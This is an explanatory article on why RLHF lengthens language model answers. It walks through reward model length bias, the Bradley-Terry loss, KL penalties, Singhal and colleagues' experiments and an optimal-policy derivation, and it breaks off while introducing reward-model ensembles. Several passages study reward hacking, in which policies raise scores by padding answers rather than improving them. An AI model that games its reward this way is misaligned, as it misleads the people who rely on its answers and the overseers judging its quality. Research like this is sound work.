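# Length inflation in RLHF as a test for leftover reward model bias

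## How RLHF works and why longer answers drew attention

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness or tone. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning (RL) then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. Language models usually write longer answers after this training. Researchers have known this since at least 2020 but still disagree about the cause. The disagreement matters because researchers can't directly read what a reward model has learned to reward, but they can easily measure length by counting tokens, the word fragments in which language models write.

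### The pipeline

Training starts from a language model that already predicts text well. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further to imitate good example answers. The resulting SFT model can follow instructions. It usually also serves as the reference model, a fixed baseline for measuring how much RL has changed the language model.

Next, annotators pick the better of two answers to a prompt. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI project, used about 65,000 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024), which describes the training of the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM, used about 222,000 comparisons.

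The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with an added output layer that turns a prompt *x* and an answer *y* into a single number, *r(x, y)*. To fit that number to the annotators' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depend only on the difference between their scores, passed through the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Writing *y_w* for the preferred answer and *y_l* for the rejected one, training minimizes

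$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" One answer gives the time in ten tokens, while another uses sixty to give the time and explain soft and hard yolks. The annotator picks the longer answer. If the reward model currently scores it 1.2 and the short one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 1.17. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. At a difference of 2.0, the loss is about 0.13.

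The loss does not include the annotator's reason for preferring the longer answer. The annotator may have found the explanation of yolks useful, or may have merely thought the longer answer looked more thorough. A reward model that learned "explains the relevant distinction" and one that learned "has more tokens" would both fit this pair, and telling them apart requires other pairs. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing.

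In the last stage the language model, which the RL literature calls the policy, writes answers to a stream of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished answer. The RL algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does this in small, bounded steps. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer method, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In either case the policy usually does not pursue the raw score alone. Stiennon and colleagues gave it the reward

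$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y), \qquad d(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer and π_ref(*y* | *x*) the probability under the reference model. Averaged over the policy's own answers, *d(x, y)* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how far their output distributions have drifted apart, and the coefficient β sets the price of drifting. If RL has made the sixty-token egg answer twenty times as probable as it was under the reference model, then with β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.05 × log 20 ≈ 0.15. The answer still nets 1.05, well above what the short one earns.

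Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to the kind the reward model could judge competently. They also showed that when the penalty is too weak, optimization can go too far. Human labelers thought the summaries improved under light optimization, but as optimization increased, their preference for the summaries fell while the predicted quality kept rising, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human judgment.

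### The growth in length

In the same project, the trained policies wrote longer summaries even though the team had tried to limit the influence of length. The task was to summarize a post in fewer than 48 tokens, and the team had kept only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48. For the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, length differences explained about a third of its advantage over supervised training. After the team corrected for length, labelers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

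Later projects handled the problem in different ways. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labelers had to judge which summary made better use of its length. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compared human with AI-generated preference labels, corrected for length afterward. Summaries averaged 132 characters from the SFT model, 161 from the model trained on human labels, and 164 from the one trained on AI labels, so the researchers used a regression to estimate how often each model would win a comparison if both summaries were equally long.

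Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), who studied the phenomenon experimentally in *A Long Way to Go*, list six earlier papers that reported longer outputs and complain that this literature "largely dismissed it as an artifact of PPO". That is slightly unfair to Stiennon and colleagues, who measured the effect and corrected for it. But correcting for length in an evaluation doesn't explain why the outputs grew longer, and few researchers had investigated the cause.

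Answers also get longer without PPO. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, includes a comparison with best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes sixteen answers and the reward model picks one. This involves no RL and no change to the language model, yet selection by the reward model more than doubled the average answer length, from 278 to 570 characters. With PPO, the average was 637. (The paper prints "tokens" for that last figure, probably by mistake.)

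A second comparison comes from ChatGLM, whose models Hou and colleagues trained with both PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO skips the loop of writing and scoring answers. It adjusts the language model directly on preference pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The 32-billion-parameter SFT model averaged 305.6 tokens per answer. The average rose to 410.9 after DPO and 379.6 after PPO, increases of about 105 and 74 tokens, which the paper rounds to 110 and 75. DPO lengthened answers more but scored slightly lower on the Chinese benchmark AlignBench, at 6.68 against 6.75 for PPO.

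Two details complicate the comparison. First, DPO in its original form needs no reward model, but Hou and colleagues used theirs to help choose the training pairs. Their result shows that PPO is not solely responsible for longer answers, but it doesn't rule out the reward model as a cause. Second, in the smaller, 6-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the average length from 255.3 to 427.5 tokens, while PPO lowered it to 237.4, even though the paper's text describes every trained model as more verbose than its SFT version. This is only one exception among four trained models, but it shows that PPO can optimize a learned reward without lengthening answers.

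RLHF still lengthens answers in newer models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 chat models with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model from 2025. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, the average answer roughly doubled in length, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 1,139 to 2,374 for the 4-billion-parameter one.

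*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) provides a counterexample. Its reward model, FLIP, scores an answer by how accurately one can reconstruct the original instruction from it, so off-topic padding lowers the score. The paper reports that policies trained with GRPO improved without a matching rise in length. The benchmarks all had checkable answers, and padding helps less there than in open-ended chat, but the result still shows that RL does not always make answers longer.

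### Length bias and length inflation

Discussions of length in RLHF often conflate length bias with length inflation. *Length bias* is a reward model's preference for longer (or shorter) answers beyond what their quality justifies. Researchers can look for it by scoring existing answers, without training a policy. *Length inflation* is the rise in average answer length from the reference model to the RL-trained model on the same prompts, and measuring it doesn't require examining the reward model. Li and colleagues use "inflation" only for unnecessary length, and also apply the term to reasoning models trained with RL on checkable answers. The broader definition used here counts any rise, whatever its cause, and has the advantage of not assuming that the added length is unnecessary before the evidence is examined.

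Bias is harder to measure than inflation because it includes only the extra score that longer answers get beyond what their quality justifies. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on RM-Bench, a public test set. That is a strong association, but part of it would be justified if the better answers in the set also tended to be longer.

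In a cleaner test, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then looked at the edits that also shortened the summary. A separate group of human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Because the better summary in these pairs was also the shorter one, the gap of almost 14 points is hard to explain except by a bias toward length that the humans did not share.

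Reward models can also be biased against longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often reward models scored a correct solution to a grade-school maths problem above an incorrect one, using solutions rewritten at two to three times the length with the same final answer. An older model built on DeBERTa did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5%, about chance, when it was concise. Four newer models showed the reverse pattern. Skywork-Qwen-8B, for example, scored 84.9% with concise correct solutions and 71.0% with verbose ones. Unless the rewriting damaged the solutions, these newer models penalise verbosity, at least in maths. Chat may be different, since the doubling that Li and colleagues recorded also occurred with a Skywork reward model.

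A reward model may favor length while a strong KL penalty keeps the policy's answers near their original length. Answers can also grow despite efforts to remove the bias, which is closer to what happened at ChatGLM. Before training the reward model, Hou and colleagues grouped their preference pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, then balanced the number of pairs won by the longer and the shorter answer within each group. Length alone should then have carried little information about the winner, but three of the four trained models still produced longer answers. The team acknowledges that it could not remove bias from the reward model entirely, so the growth may come from *residual length bias*, the part of the preference that remains after a correction. It may also have another cause, and the token counts alone cannot show which explanation is right.

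### Length as a probe

Researchers usually assess a reward model by giving it a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a known winner, and counting how often the winner gets the higher score. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench work this way. Such a test can miss a preference for length, for two reasons.

Ranking accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, whereas RL responds to the size of the margin. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, but in the formula for *R* it has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model becomes a tenth as large relative to the reward. A small bonus for length that never changes a ranking in the test set can still outweigh that penalty.

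The other is coverage. A test set contains answers chosen in advance, whereas RL samples new answers from a policy that keeps changing, and each update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. RL in effect searches for whatever the reward model rewards, including things no one thought to test. If each additional paragraph raises the reward slightly, a benchmark that pairs answers of similar length won't detect this, but hundreds of updates may add up to a visible change in the policy.

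Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove a version of this for attempts to correct a single bias in a reward model. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference model. Every score computable on the fixed test data is the same in all four, even for an evaluator who knows the true quality of each test answer. After optimization, though, the correction succeeds cleanly in one case, succeeds but shifts another trait in the second, only moves the problem to a different trait in the third, and does harm by overcorrecting in the fourth. Measurements on the optimized policies' own answers do distinguish the cases. The proof shows that static tests can miss these differences, but not how often they do. As practical evidence, they cite Ivison and others (2024), who found that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy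 under PPO.

Length is easy to track in the optimized policy because counting tokens requires no judge, and a policy can add tokens far more easily than insight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases where policies raise the reward without doing the intended task better. Wang, Tian and colleagues rank exploiting style, particularly length, as the most common kind. They argue that human raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness. A reward model that must compress many aspects of quality into one number then retains length more easily than subtler signals.

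That account may be right, but the growth in length alone doesn't establish it, because there are three possible explanations. The reward model may prefer length for its own sake. Optimization may have amplified a slight preference for length, or added length that no preference in the reward model explains. Or longer answers may be partly better, in which case some of the growth is what the annotators wanted.

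Better reward models should slow the growth in answer length if that growth comes from a flaw in the models' scores. If much of the added length comes from optimization, a better reward model might change little. If longer answers really are better, an accurate reward model should keep rewarding them until extra length stops helping.

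## The view that length growth shows what the reward model prefers

The most direct explanation for longer answers is that the reward model scores them higher and RL optimizes for those scores. If so, when a policy's answers double in length during RL, the growth shows a preference that was in the reward model from the start. Singhal and colleagues made the most detailed case for this view. In the abstract of their revised version, accepted at COLM in 2024, they identify reward models as the dominant source of the length bias.

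The paper splits the reward gain into parts, examines how the reward models learned, and then changes one stage of the pipeline at a time to see which stages affect length. It does this because scores and lengths rising together would not be enough to show that the reward model prefers longer outputs.

### The experiments

All the models started from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. To run PPO on two graphics processors, the team used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The preferences came from three datasets. WebGPT contains about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, with upvotes determining which answer is preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies that no human judged. A language model wrote both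 replies in each pair, and the one it wrote under an instruction such as to be unhelpful is labeled as the worse reply.

The team trained a reward model and ran PPO separately for each dataset. They then sampled answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset, capping each answer at 256 tokens. Mean length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The final Stack mean is right at the cap, so nearly every answer must have reached it, and the real growth there is unknown.

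In one of the paper's samples, the SFT model answered the question of why adults don't roll out of bed with a single sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the model gave a seven-sentence answer that mentioned discomfort, the risk of injury and medical conditions, then concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice.

These runs were successes by the usual standard. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models preferred the PPO answers to the SFT answers 58% of the time on WebGPT and Stack and 63% of the time on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues put little weight on these win rates because the simulated annotators may also favor length, and they rely more on the reward itself.

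### How much of the reward gain comes from length

PPO raised the average reward on all three datasets. To find out how much of the rise came from longer answers, the team computed the non-length reward gain (NRG), which compares SFT and PPO answers of similar length. They sorted the answers of both models into buckets 20 tokens wide, took the difference in mean reward within each bucket, and averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it:

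$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers from both models in bucket *b*, and *N* is the total across all buckets. An invented example with two buckets and 100 answers from each model shows how the measure works.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 80, averaging 0.0 | 20, averaging 1.0 | 0.20 |
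| PPO model | 20, averaging 0.2 | 80, averaging 1.1 | 0.92 |

The overall gain is 0.72. Short answers improved by 0.2 and long ones by 0.1, and each bucket holds half of the 200 answers, so the NRG is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, or 21% of the gain. The other 0.57, which a policy could get without writing better answers of any given length, comes from the shift between buckets. PPO moved 60% of the answers from the short bucket to the long one, where the average score over both models is 0.95 higher, so the shift adds 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57.

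In the real data, the non-length reward gain (NRG) made up 2.0% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. The improvement on WebGPT almost disappears among outputs of similar length.

The 2.0% figure is less precise than it looks. After PPO, few WebGPT answers were as short as the SFT model's, which left little to compare in many length buckets. The team therefore repeated the calculation with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the two sets of lengths closer together. The NRG shares were then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD, so length still accounted for more than 80% of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. The Stack result is harder to interpret. Its SFT answers were already so near the cap that PPO had little room to gain reward by lengthening them, so the NRG share would be high even if the reward model strongly favored length.

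NRG also has a limit that no choice of buckets removes, which is that it counts as "length" everything that comes with length. Another of the paper's samples is a multiple-choice question about what a magnet can separate. The SFT model gave a wrong answer in a few words, while the PPO model picked the right one and explained it at length. If the reward model gave a higher score for the explanation, NRG would still attribute the gain to length, because the explanation takes more tokens. A low NRG therefore shows that scores rise with length, but not whether the longer answers deserve the higher scores.

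### What the reward models learned

To measure the preference directly, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and score among the eight, and averaged the correlations over prompts. The average was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

Comparing answers to the same prompt matters here because RL responds only to score differences between those answers. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. A correlation between length and score pooled over all prompts also reflects differences between questions, since some questions call for long answers and a reward model may also score everything written about them higher or lower. The two measures can differ widely. When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published length correction on the AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the pooled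 correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but within prompts all four recent reward models ended up with negative correlations.

The preference data show a much weaker pattern. The longer answer wins in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs, so always picking the longer answer would do only somewhat better than chance. WebGPT also has the weakest skew but the strongest correlation between length and reward, which doesn't fit a simple account in which reward models copy the skew of their data.

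Part of this gap comes from how the correlation is calculated. It measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length, so a reward model that learned only length would have a within-prompt correlation near 1, even if the length skew in its training data was slight. The correlation will be high wherever the reward model has learned little besides length. That fits WebGPT, where the reward model agreed with held-out human choices only 61.5% of the time, against 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD.

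The paper's analysis of training supports the same reading. The team trained each reward model for five passes through its data. For every training pair, they recorded the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one, and averaged this margin over passes two to five. A large positive average means the reward model was confidently right about the pair, and a large negative one means it was confidently wrong. Most pairs had an average margin near zero, so the models never learned to tell the two answers apart. The team then sorted the pairs by margin and checked how often the preferred answer was the longer one.

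The two rose together almost linearly. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when the reward model was confidently right, and the shorter one when the model was confidently wrong and scored the longer answer higher. Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small number of "easy" pairs, in which the longer answer is the preferred one, can shape the whole reward model when it learns little from the rest of the data.

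The confident errors are the paper's best evidence that the reward model has a length bias and is not just responding fairly to better answers. In those pairs the label favors the shorter answer, so the reward model can't be tracking what the label records. Some labels may be wrong, because forum upvotes depend partly on how early an answer was posted, and RLCD bases its labels on the prompts used to generate the answers. But random label errors alone would not make the model's confident mistakes correlate with length. The reward models used in the PPO runs were trained for only one or two passes, while the analysis covers similar models trained for longer. The PPO models' accuracy on held-out pairs was not much lower.

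### Altering PPO and altering the data

Singhal and colleagues tried changing both PPO and the reward model's training data. If the preference for length is in the reward model, changes to PPO should slow the growth in length without ending it, and changes to the training data should reduce it more.

They tried four changes to PPO, each on all three datasets. They tripled the KL coefficient β from 0.04 to 0.12. They discarded answers more than 24 tokens above the SFT model's typical length, so that PPO never reinforced them. They added a term to the reward that is positive for answers below that typical length and negative for answers above it. They also rescaled the rewards by a running mean and standard deviation, a common way to stabilize training.

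Four of the twelve runs failed to raise the reward: those with the length penalty on WebGPT and Stack, and those that discarded long answers on Stack and RLCD. In the other eight, mean length still ended above the SFT level, and the reward ended below that of standard PPO. The RLCD run with the length penalty settled at 72 tokens, although the penalty began at 50. Tripling β on RLCD did not shorten the answers, which averaged 97 tokens, against 94 with standard PPO.

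The results on WebGPT are more mixed. The three changes that worked each cut mean length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, compared with 100 for the SFT model. Each removed about four-fifths of the growth without changing the reward model. The remaining fifth does suggest that the scores rewarded length, but the amount of growth evidently depended heavily on how the team ran PPO. The removed tokens also seem to have added little value. Simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers to those of standard PPO 49% of the time with rescaling and 48% when the team discarded long answers, neither significantly different from an even split.

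The main change to the data was balancing. The team grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens, and dropped pairs from each group until the longer answer won as often as the shorter. A second change, augmentation, added pairs in which a rejected answer to the question beats an answer to a different question, which trains the reward model to favor relevance. A third, truncation, kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had been uncertain, about half of the total. The team then ran standard PPO against each new reward model except the balanced WebGPT one, whose accuracy of 52.6% was close to chance.

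| Dataset and SFT length | Reward model | Within-prompt correlation | Mean length after PPO | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 100 tokens | standard | 0.72 | 230 | – |
| | augmented | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| | truncated | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Stack, 203 tokens | standard | 0.55 | 257 | – |
| | balanced | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| | augmented | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| | truncated | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
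| RLCD, 59 tokens | standard | 0.67 | 94 | – |
| | balanced | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| | augmented | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| | truncated | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

The balanced Stack run is the strongest result for the view. It changed only the reward model, keeping the same starting policy and algorithm as the standard PPO run. Answers shrank to 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the SFT model wrote, instead of growing to the cap, and the simulated annotators preferred them to the standard PPO answers 57% of the time. None of the PPO-side changes produced anything similar. The balanced reward model was less accurate, at 61.9% against 70%, though some of the standard model's extra accuracy may have come from guessing by length.

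Balancing did not work as well on RLCD. The reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length, barely below the original 0.67, even though length no longer predicted the winner in the training data. Something else in the longer replies, perhaps a style that goes with the "helpful" instruction, must have kept the scores correlated with length. The ChatGLM team also balanced its preference pairs and still saw length grow in three of four models, so balancing the data evidently doesn't guarantee that the reward model will lose its length bias.

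The table's results also make it hard to infer the size of the bias from the amount of length growth. On RLCD, the reward model with augmentation had the lowest correlation of the four but led to the longest answers. On WebGPT, two reward models with correlations of 0.35 and 0.67 led to answers of nearly the same length.

This is likely because a correlation leaves out the scale of the scores. One reward model might add 0.001 per token and respond to nothing else, while another adds 0.01 per token along with large differences for relevance and accuracy. The first model's scores would correlate perfectly with length, while the second's might correlate only modestly. But the second gives ten times as much reward for each extra token, and PPO responds to that reward. A better test of the view would compare length growth with the reward per added token, measured by varying length while holding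 content as constant as possible.

### A reward model that does not favor length

PPO might also lengthen answers regardless of the reward. To check, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness on comparisons from Anthropic. Within a prompt, its scores correlated with answer length at about −0.3, presumably because refusals are both short and safe. PPO against this reward model did not lengthen answers once training had converged.

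This is a useful control, because an algorithm that added length by itself should have added some here. But it is a small one, which the team describes in one paragraph of an appendix, and they report that the outputs eventually started to look strange. Because the correlation is negative, the result shows only that PPO does not overcome a reward model that favors shorter outputs. A tendency of the algorithm itself would be easiest to see with a neutral reward model, which this control does not cover.

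The team also replaced PPO with DPO on the same preference data. Mean length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. This growth without PPO is consistent with the length bias starting in the preferences and in what models learn from them most easily. Length grew less than under PPO on all three datasets, so the optimization method also mattered.

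### Parallel evidence from another group

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) independently reached similar conclusions with different data in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, scored 4,000 answers from an SFT model, and found that scores rose with length. They then ran PPO on three models of about 7 billion parameters, labeled BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca. Average answer length rose from 502 to 513 for BLOOMZ, from 468 to 503 for LLaMA, and from 513 to 689 for Alpaca.

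They repeated the runs with reward models trained to rely less on length. During this training, a small second model learns simple cues such as length, and the researchers discard it before PPO. The average lengths were then 507, 485 and 586. On these prompts and on a second set, the corrected reward model removed more than half of the growth for all three starting models. As with the balanced Stack data, changing the reward model changed the length, but this time the length did not fall below its starting point.

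Shen and colleagues also ran PPO with the small cue-collecting model as the only source of reward. Alpaca's answers grew to a length of 684, almost exactly as long as under the full reward model. If the small model learned little besides length, it pushed answers to be longer as strongly as the full model did.

As with the RLCD results, though, their correlations did not predict how much the answers grew. Alpaca's reward model had the weakest correlation between length and score, at about 0.18, yet Alpaca's answers grew the most. BLOOMZ's reward model had the strongest, at about 0.39, and BLOOMZ's answers grew by 11. The comparison is loose because the three differ in more than their length bias.

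### From growth back to the reward model

These experiments start with a known reward model and measure how long the answers become. Using length growth as a test means inferring a flaw in the reward model from longer answers, which is a weaker step.

The rise in average WebGPT answer length from 100 to 230 tokens can't measure how much length the reward model preferred, because training and evaluation used different caps. On WebGPT and RLCD, PPO training cut answers off at 156 tokens, while the evaluation allowed 256. Much of the WebGPT policy's text at evaluation therefore lay past the point where the reward model had ever scored its answers. The reward could have taught the policy not to stop before 156 tokens, but the policy's behavior beyond that was extrapolation. The run that discarded long WebGPT answers shows the same effect on a smaller scale. PPO never reinforced an answer above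 124 tokens, yet the average was still 127.

The failed runs are ambiguous as well. Singhal and colleagues take them as a sign of how much PPO depended on length, since the reward stopped rising once PPO could no longer raise it by lengthening answers. They may be right, but too steep a length penalty, or a cutoff that discards too many answers, could also stall training even with a good reward model. They note that stricter versions generally hampered convergence. The failures occurred with the two changes that acted on length directly, which would have been the strongest tests of the view.

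Singhal and colleagues warned in 2023 that their findings might not extend to larger closed models or to better preference data. A check with a 13-billion-parameter reward model showed only a small gain in accuracy, but reward models have since changed in ways other than size. Some now penalize verbosity, at least in maths, which *One Bias After Another* links to training data curated to remove the preference for long answers.

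Two RL experiments have used one of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and they offer a more direct test than anything available in 2023. In the GRPO run by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's answers doubled in length, which they attribute to a length bias in the reward. Lamparth and colleagues used the same reward model and algorithm to train a smaller policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for 600 steps. With no length penalty, mean length rose about 6%, from 192 to 204 tokens.

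Both experiments used the same reward model, so it cannot explain the gap between their results. Their starting policies, evaluation prompts and training settings differed, and any of these could explain it. Judged by length growth alone, the reward model would seem to have a serious length bias in the first experiment and almost none in the second. A length preference in the scores may well start the growth, as the balanced Stack run suggests, but how far the growth goes depends on how the policy and the optimizer respond to that preference.

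## The view that optimization amplifies or adds length

Researchers who attribute part of the growth to optimization make two claims. One is that training amplifies a slight preference for length in the reward model, producing much longer answers. The other is that the RL algorithm adds length because of how it computes updates, and would do so even if the reward did not depend on length.

Amplification and added length both imply that growth in length overstates the reward model's preference, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different causes. Amplification follows from the objective that RLHF maximizes, so any algorithm that maximizes this objective well will show amplification. Added length depends on a few lines of code in particular algorithms, which developers can change without touching the reward model.

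### The policy that RL aims for

The trade-off between high scores and the KL penalty has an exact solution, a standard result on which Lamparth and colleagues build their proofs:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy reweights the reference model's answers, making high-scoring ones more probable. In the egg example, the sixty-token answer scored 0.8 higher than the ten-token one, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that annotators would prefer it 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer against the shorter by e^8, or about 3,000. If the reference model wrote the two equally often, the optimal policy would almost never write the short one. It would match the annotators' 69% only at β = 1.

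The optimization in this calculation is working as intended. It favors the highest-scoring answers that the KL penalty allows, and a mild preference for length is enough to determine which answers those are.

The solution depends on the scores only through *r*/β, so rescaling the scores has the same effect as changing β. Doubling all the scores in the egg example would raise the factor from 3,000 to nearly nine million without changing any ranking. Developers also change the scale when they divide the scores by the standard deviation in the current batch. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this makes the effective KL coefficient β times that standard deviation, which can drift as the policy changes.

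### How far the mean length moves

To see what the reweighting does to length, assume that for a given prompt the scores and lengths of the reference model's answers follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the scores, σ the standard deviation of the lengths (not the function in the Bradley-Terry formula), and ρ the within-prompt correlation. Each answer's length *L* then splits into a part that follows its score and a remainder ε that is independent of it:

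$$L = \bar L + \frac{\rho\sigma}{s}\,(r - \bar r) + \varepsilon$$

Multiplying probabilities by e^(*r*/β) reweights responses only by their scores. If the scores are normally distributed, this raises their mean by *s*²/β and leaves their spread unchanged, which can be checked by completing the square in the exponent. The part of length that the score does not predict stays the same. Mean length therefore rises by ρσ/*s* times *s*²/β, which equals the covariance of score and length divided by β.

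The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is the squared distance between their means divided by 2*s*². Here that comes to *s*²/(2β²), so *s*/β equals √(2KL), and the rise in mean length is

$$\Delta L = \frac{\text{Cov}(r, L)}{\beta} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma\, s}{\beta} = \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$$

Suppose lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, β is 0.1, and ρ is 0.72, the correlation Singhal and colleagues measured on WebGPT. Then *s*/β is 4, the KL divergence is 8 nats, and mean length rises by 0.72 × 50 × 4 = 144 tokens. The table compares this with other reward models at the same β and σ.

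| Reward model | Correlation with length | Spread of scores | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.72 | 0.4 | 8 | 144 |
| Half the correlation | 0.36 | 0.4 | 8 | 72 |
| Half the correlation, twice the spread | 0.36 | 0.8 | 32 | 144 |
| Length-only reward | 1.00 | 0.4 | 8 | 200 |
| Perfect measure of quality | 0.20 | 0.4 | 8 | 40 |

Halving the correlation halves the growth only if the spread of the scores stays the same. A better reward model may well have more widely spread scores, because Bradley-Terry training increases the margin on pairs that the model can distinguish. If the spread doubles, the policy moves four times as far in KL divergence, and length grows by 144 tokens again. Length growth would then be unchanged even though the reward model had improved. Normalizing the scores removes the difference in spread, so halving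 the correlation then halves the growth.

Optimizing for length alone gives the largest possible increase in mean length at a given KL divergence. In the starting example, where lengths are normally distributed, no policy within 8 nats of the reference model can raise mean length by more than 200 tokens. Length growth is therefore easier to interpret as a fraction of this maximum than as a token count. Here the fraction is 144/200, which equals the correlation of 0.72. Calculating it requires the KL divergence and the spread of lengths, which reports of length growth often omit.

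Optimizing even a perfect reward lengthens answers if better answers tend to be longer. The last row assumes a reward equal to true quality and a correlation of only 0.2 between quality and length, and the policy still gains 40 tokens. None of this gain is length bias as defined earlier. Lamparth and colleagues derive the same effect for several traits. In one of their cases, a correction removes a trait from the reward entirely, but the optimized policy still shows more of that trait than the reference model because it is correlated with another trait that the reward favors.

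The formula also gives the length increase for the two reward models compared earlier, which add 0.001 and 0.01 per token. The average reward per added token is ρ*s*/σ, so the rise in mean length equals this average times σ²/β. With the same σ and β, the first reward model lengthens answers by 25 tokens and the second by 250, although the first has the higher correlation with length.

### Limits of the formula

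Real response lengths are not normally distributed. They can't fall below zero, they often have a long upper tail, and training caps cut them off. In the starting example, the mean score also rises by four standard deviations, into a range that the reference model's responses almost never reach. The formula assumes that scores keep rising with length at the same rate in that range, but an actual reward model might stop rewarding extra text or start penalizing it. Lamparth and colleagues say their own Gaussian examples are not meant as empirical models of RLHF.

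PPO may also stop well short of the optimum. If the formula held exactly, tripling β would cut length growth to a third. When Singhal and colleagues tripled it, growth fell to less than a third on WebGPT and did not fall at all on RLCD. The formula is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting token counts.

### Amplification in trained policies

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and others at Google tested a possible remedy for amplification. They examined whether an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores are combined, is harder for a policy to exploit than a single reward model. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one scores too high should get more accurate scores from the rest.

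To get reward models that make different mistakes, the team pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. One task was summarizing Reddit posts, with preference data from Stiennon and colleagues.

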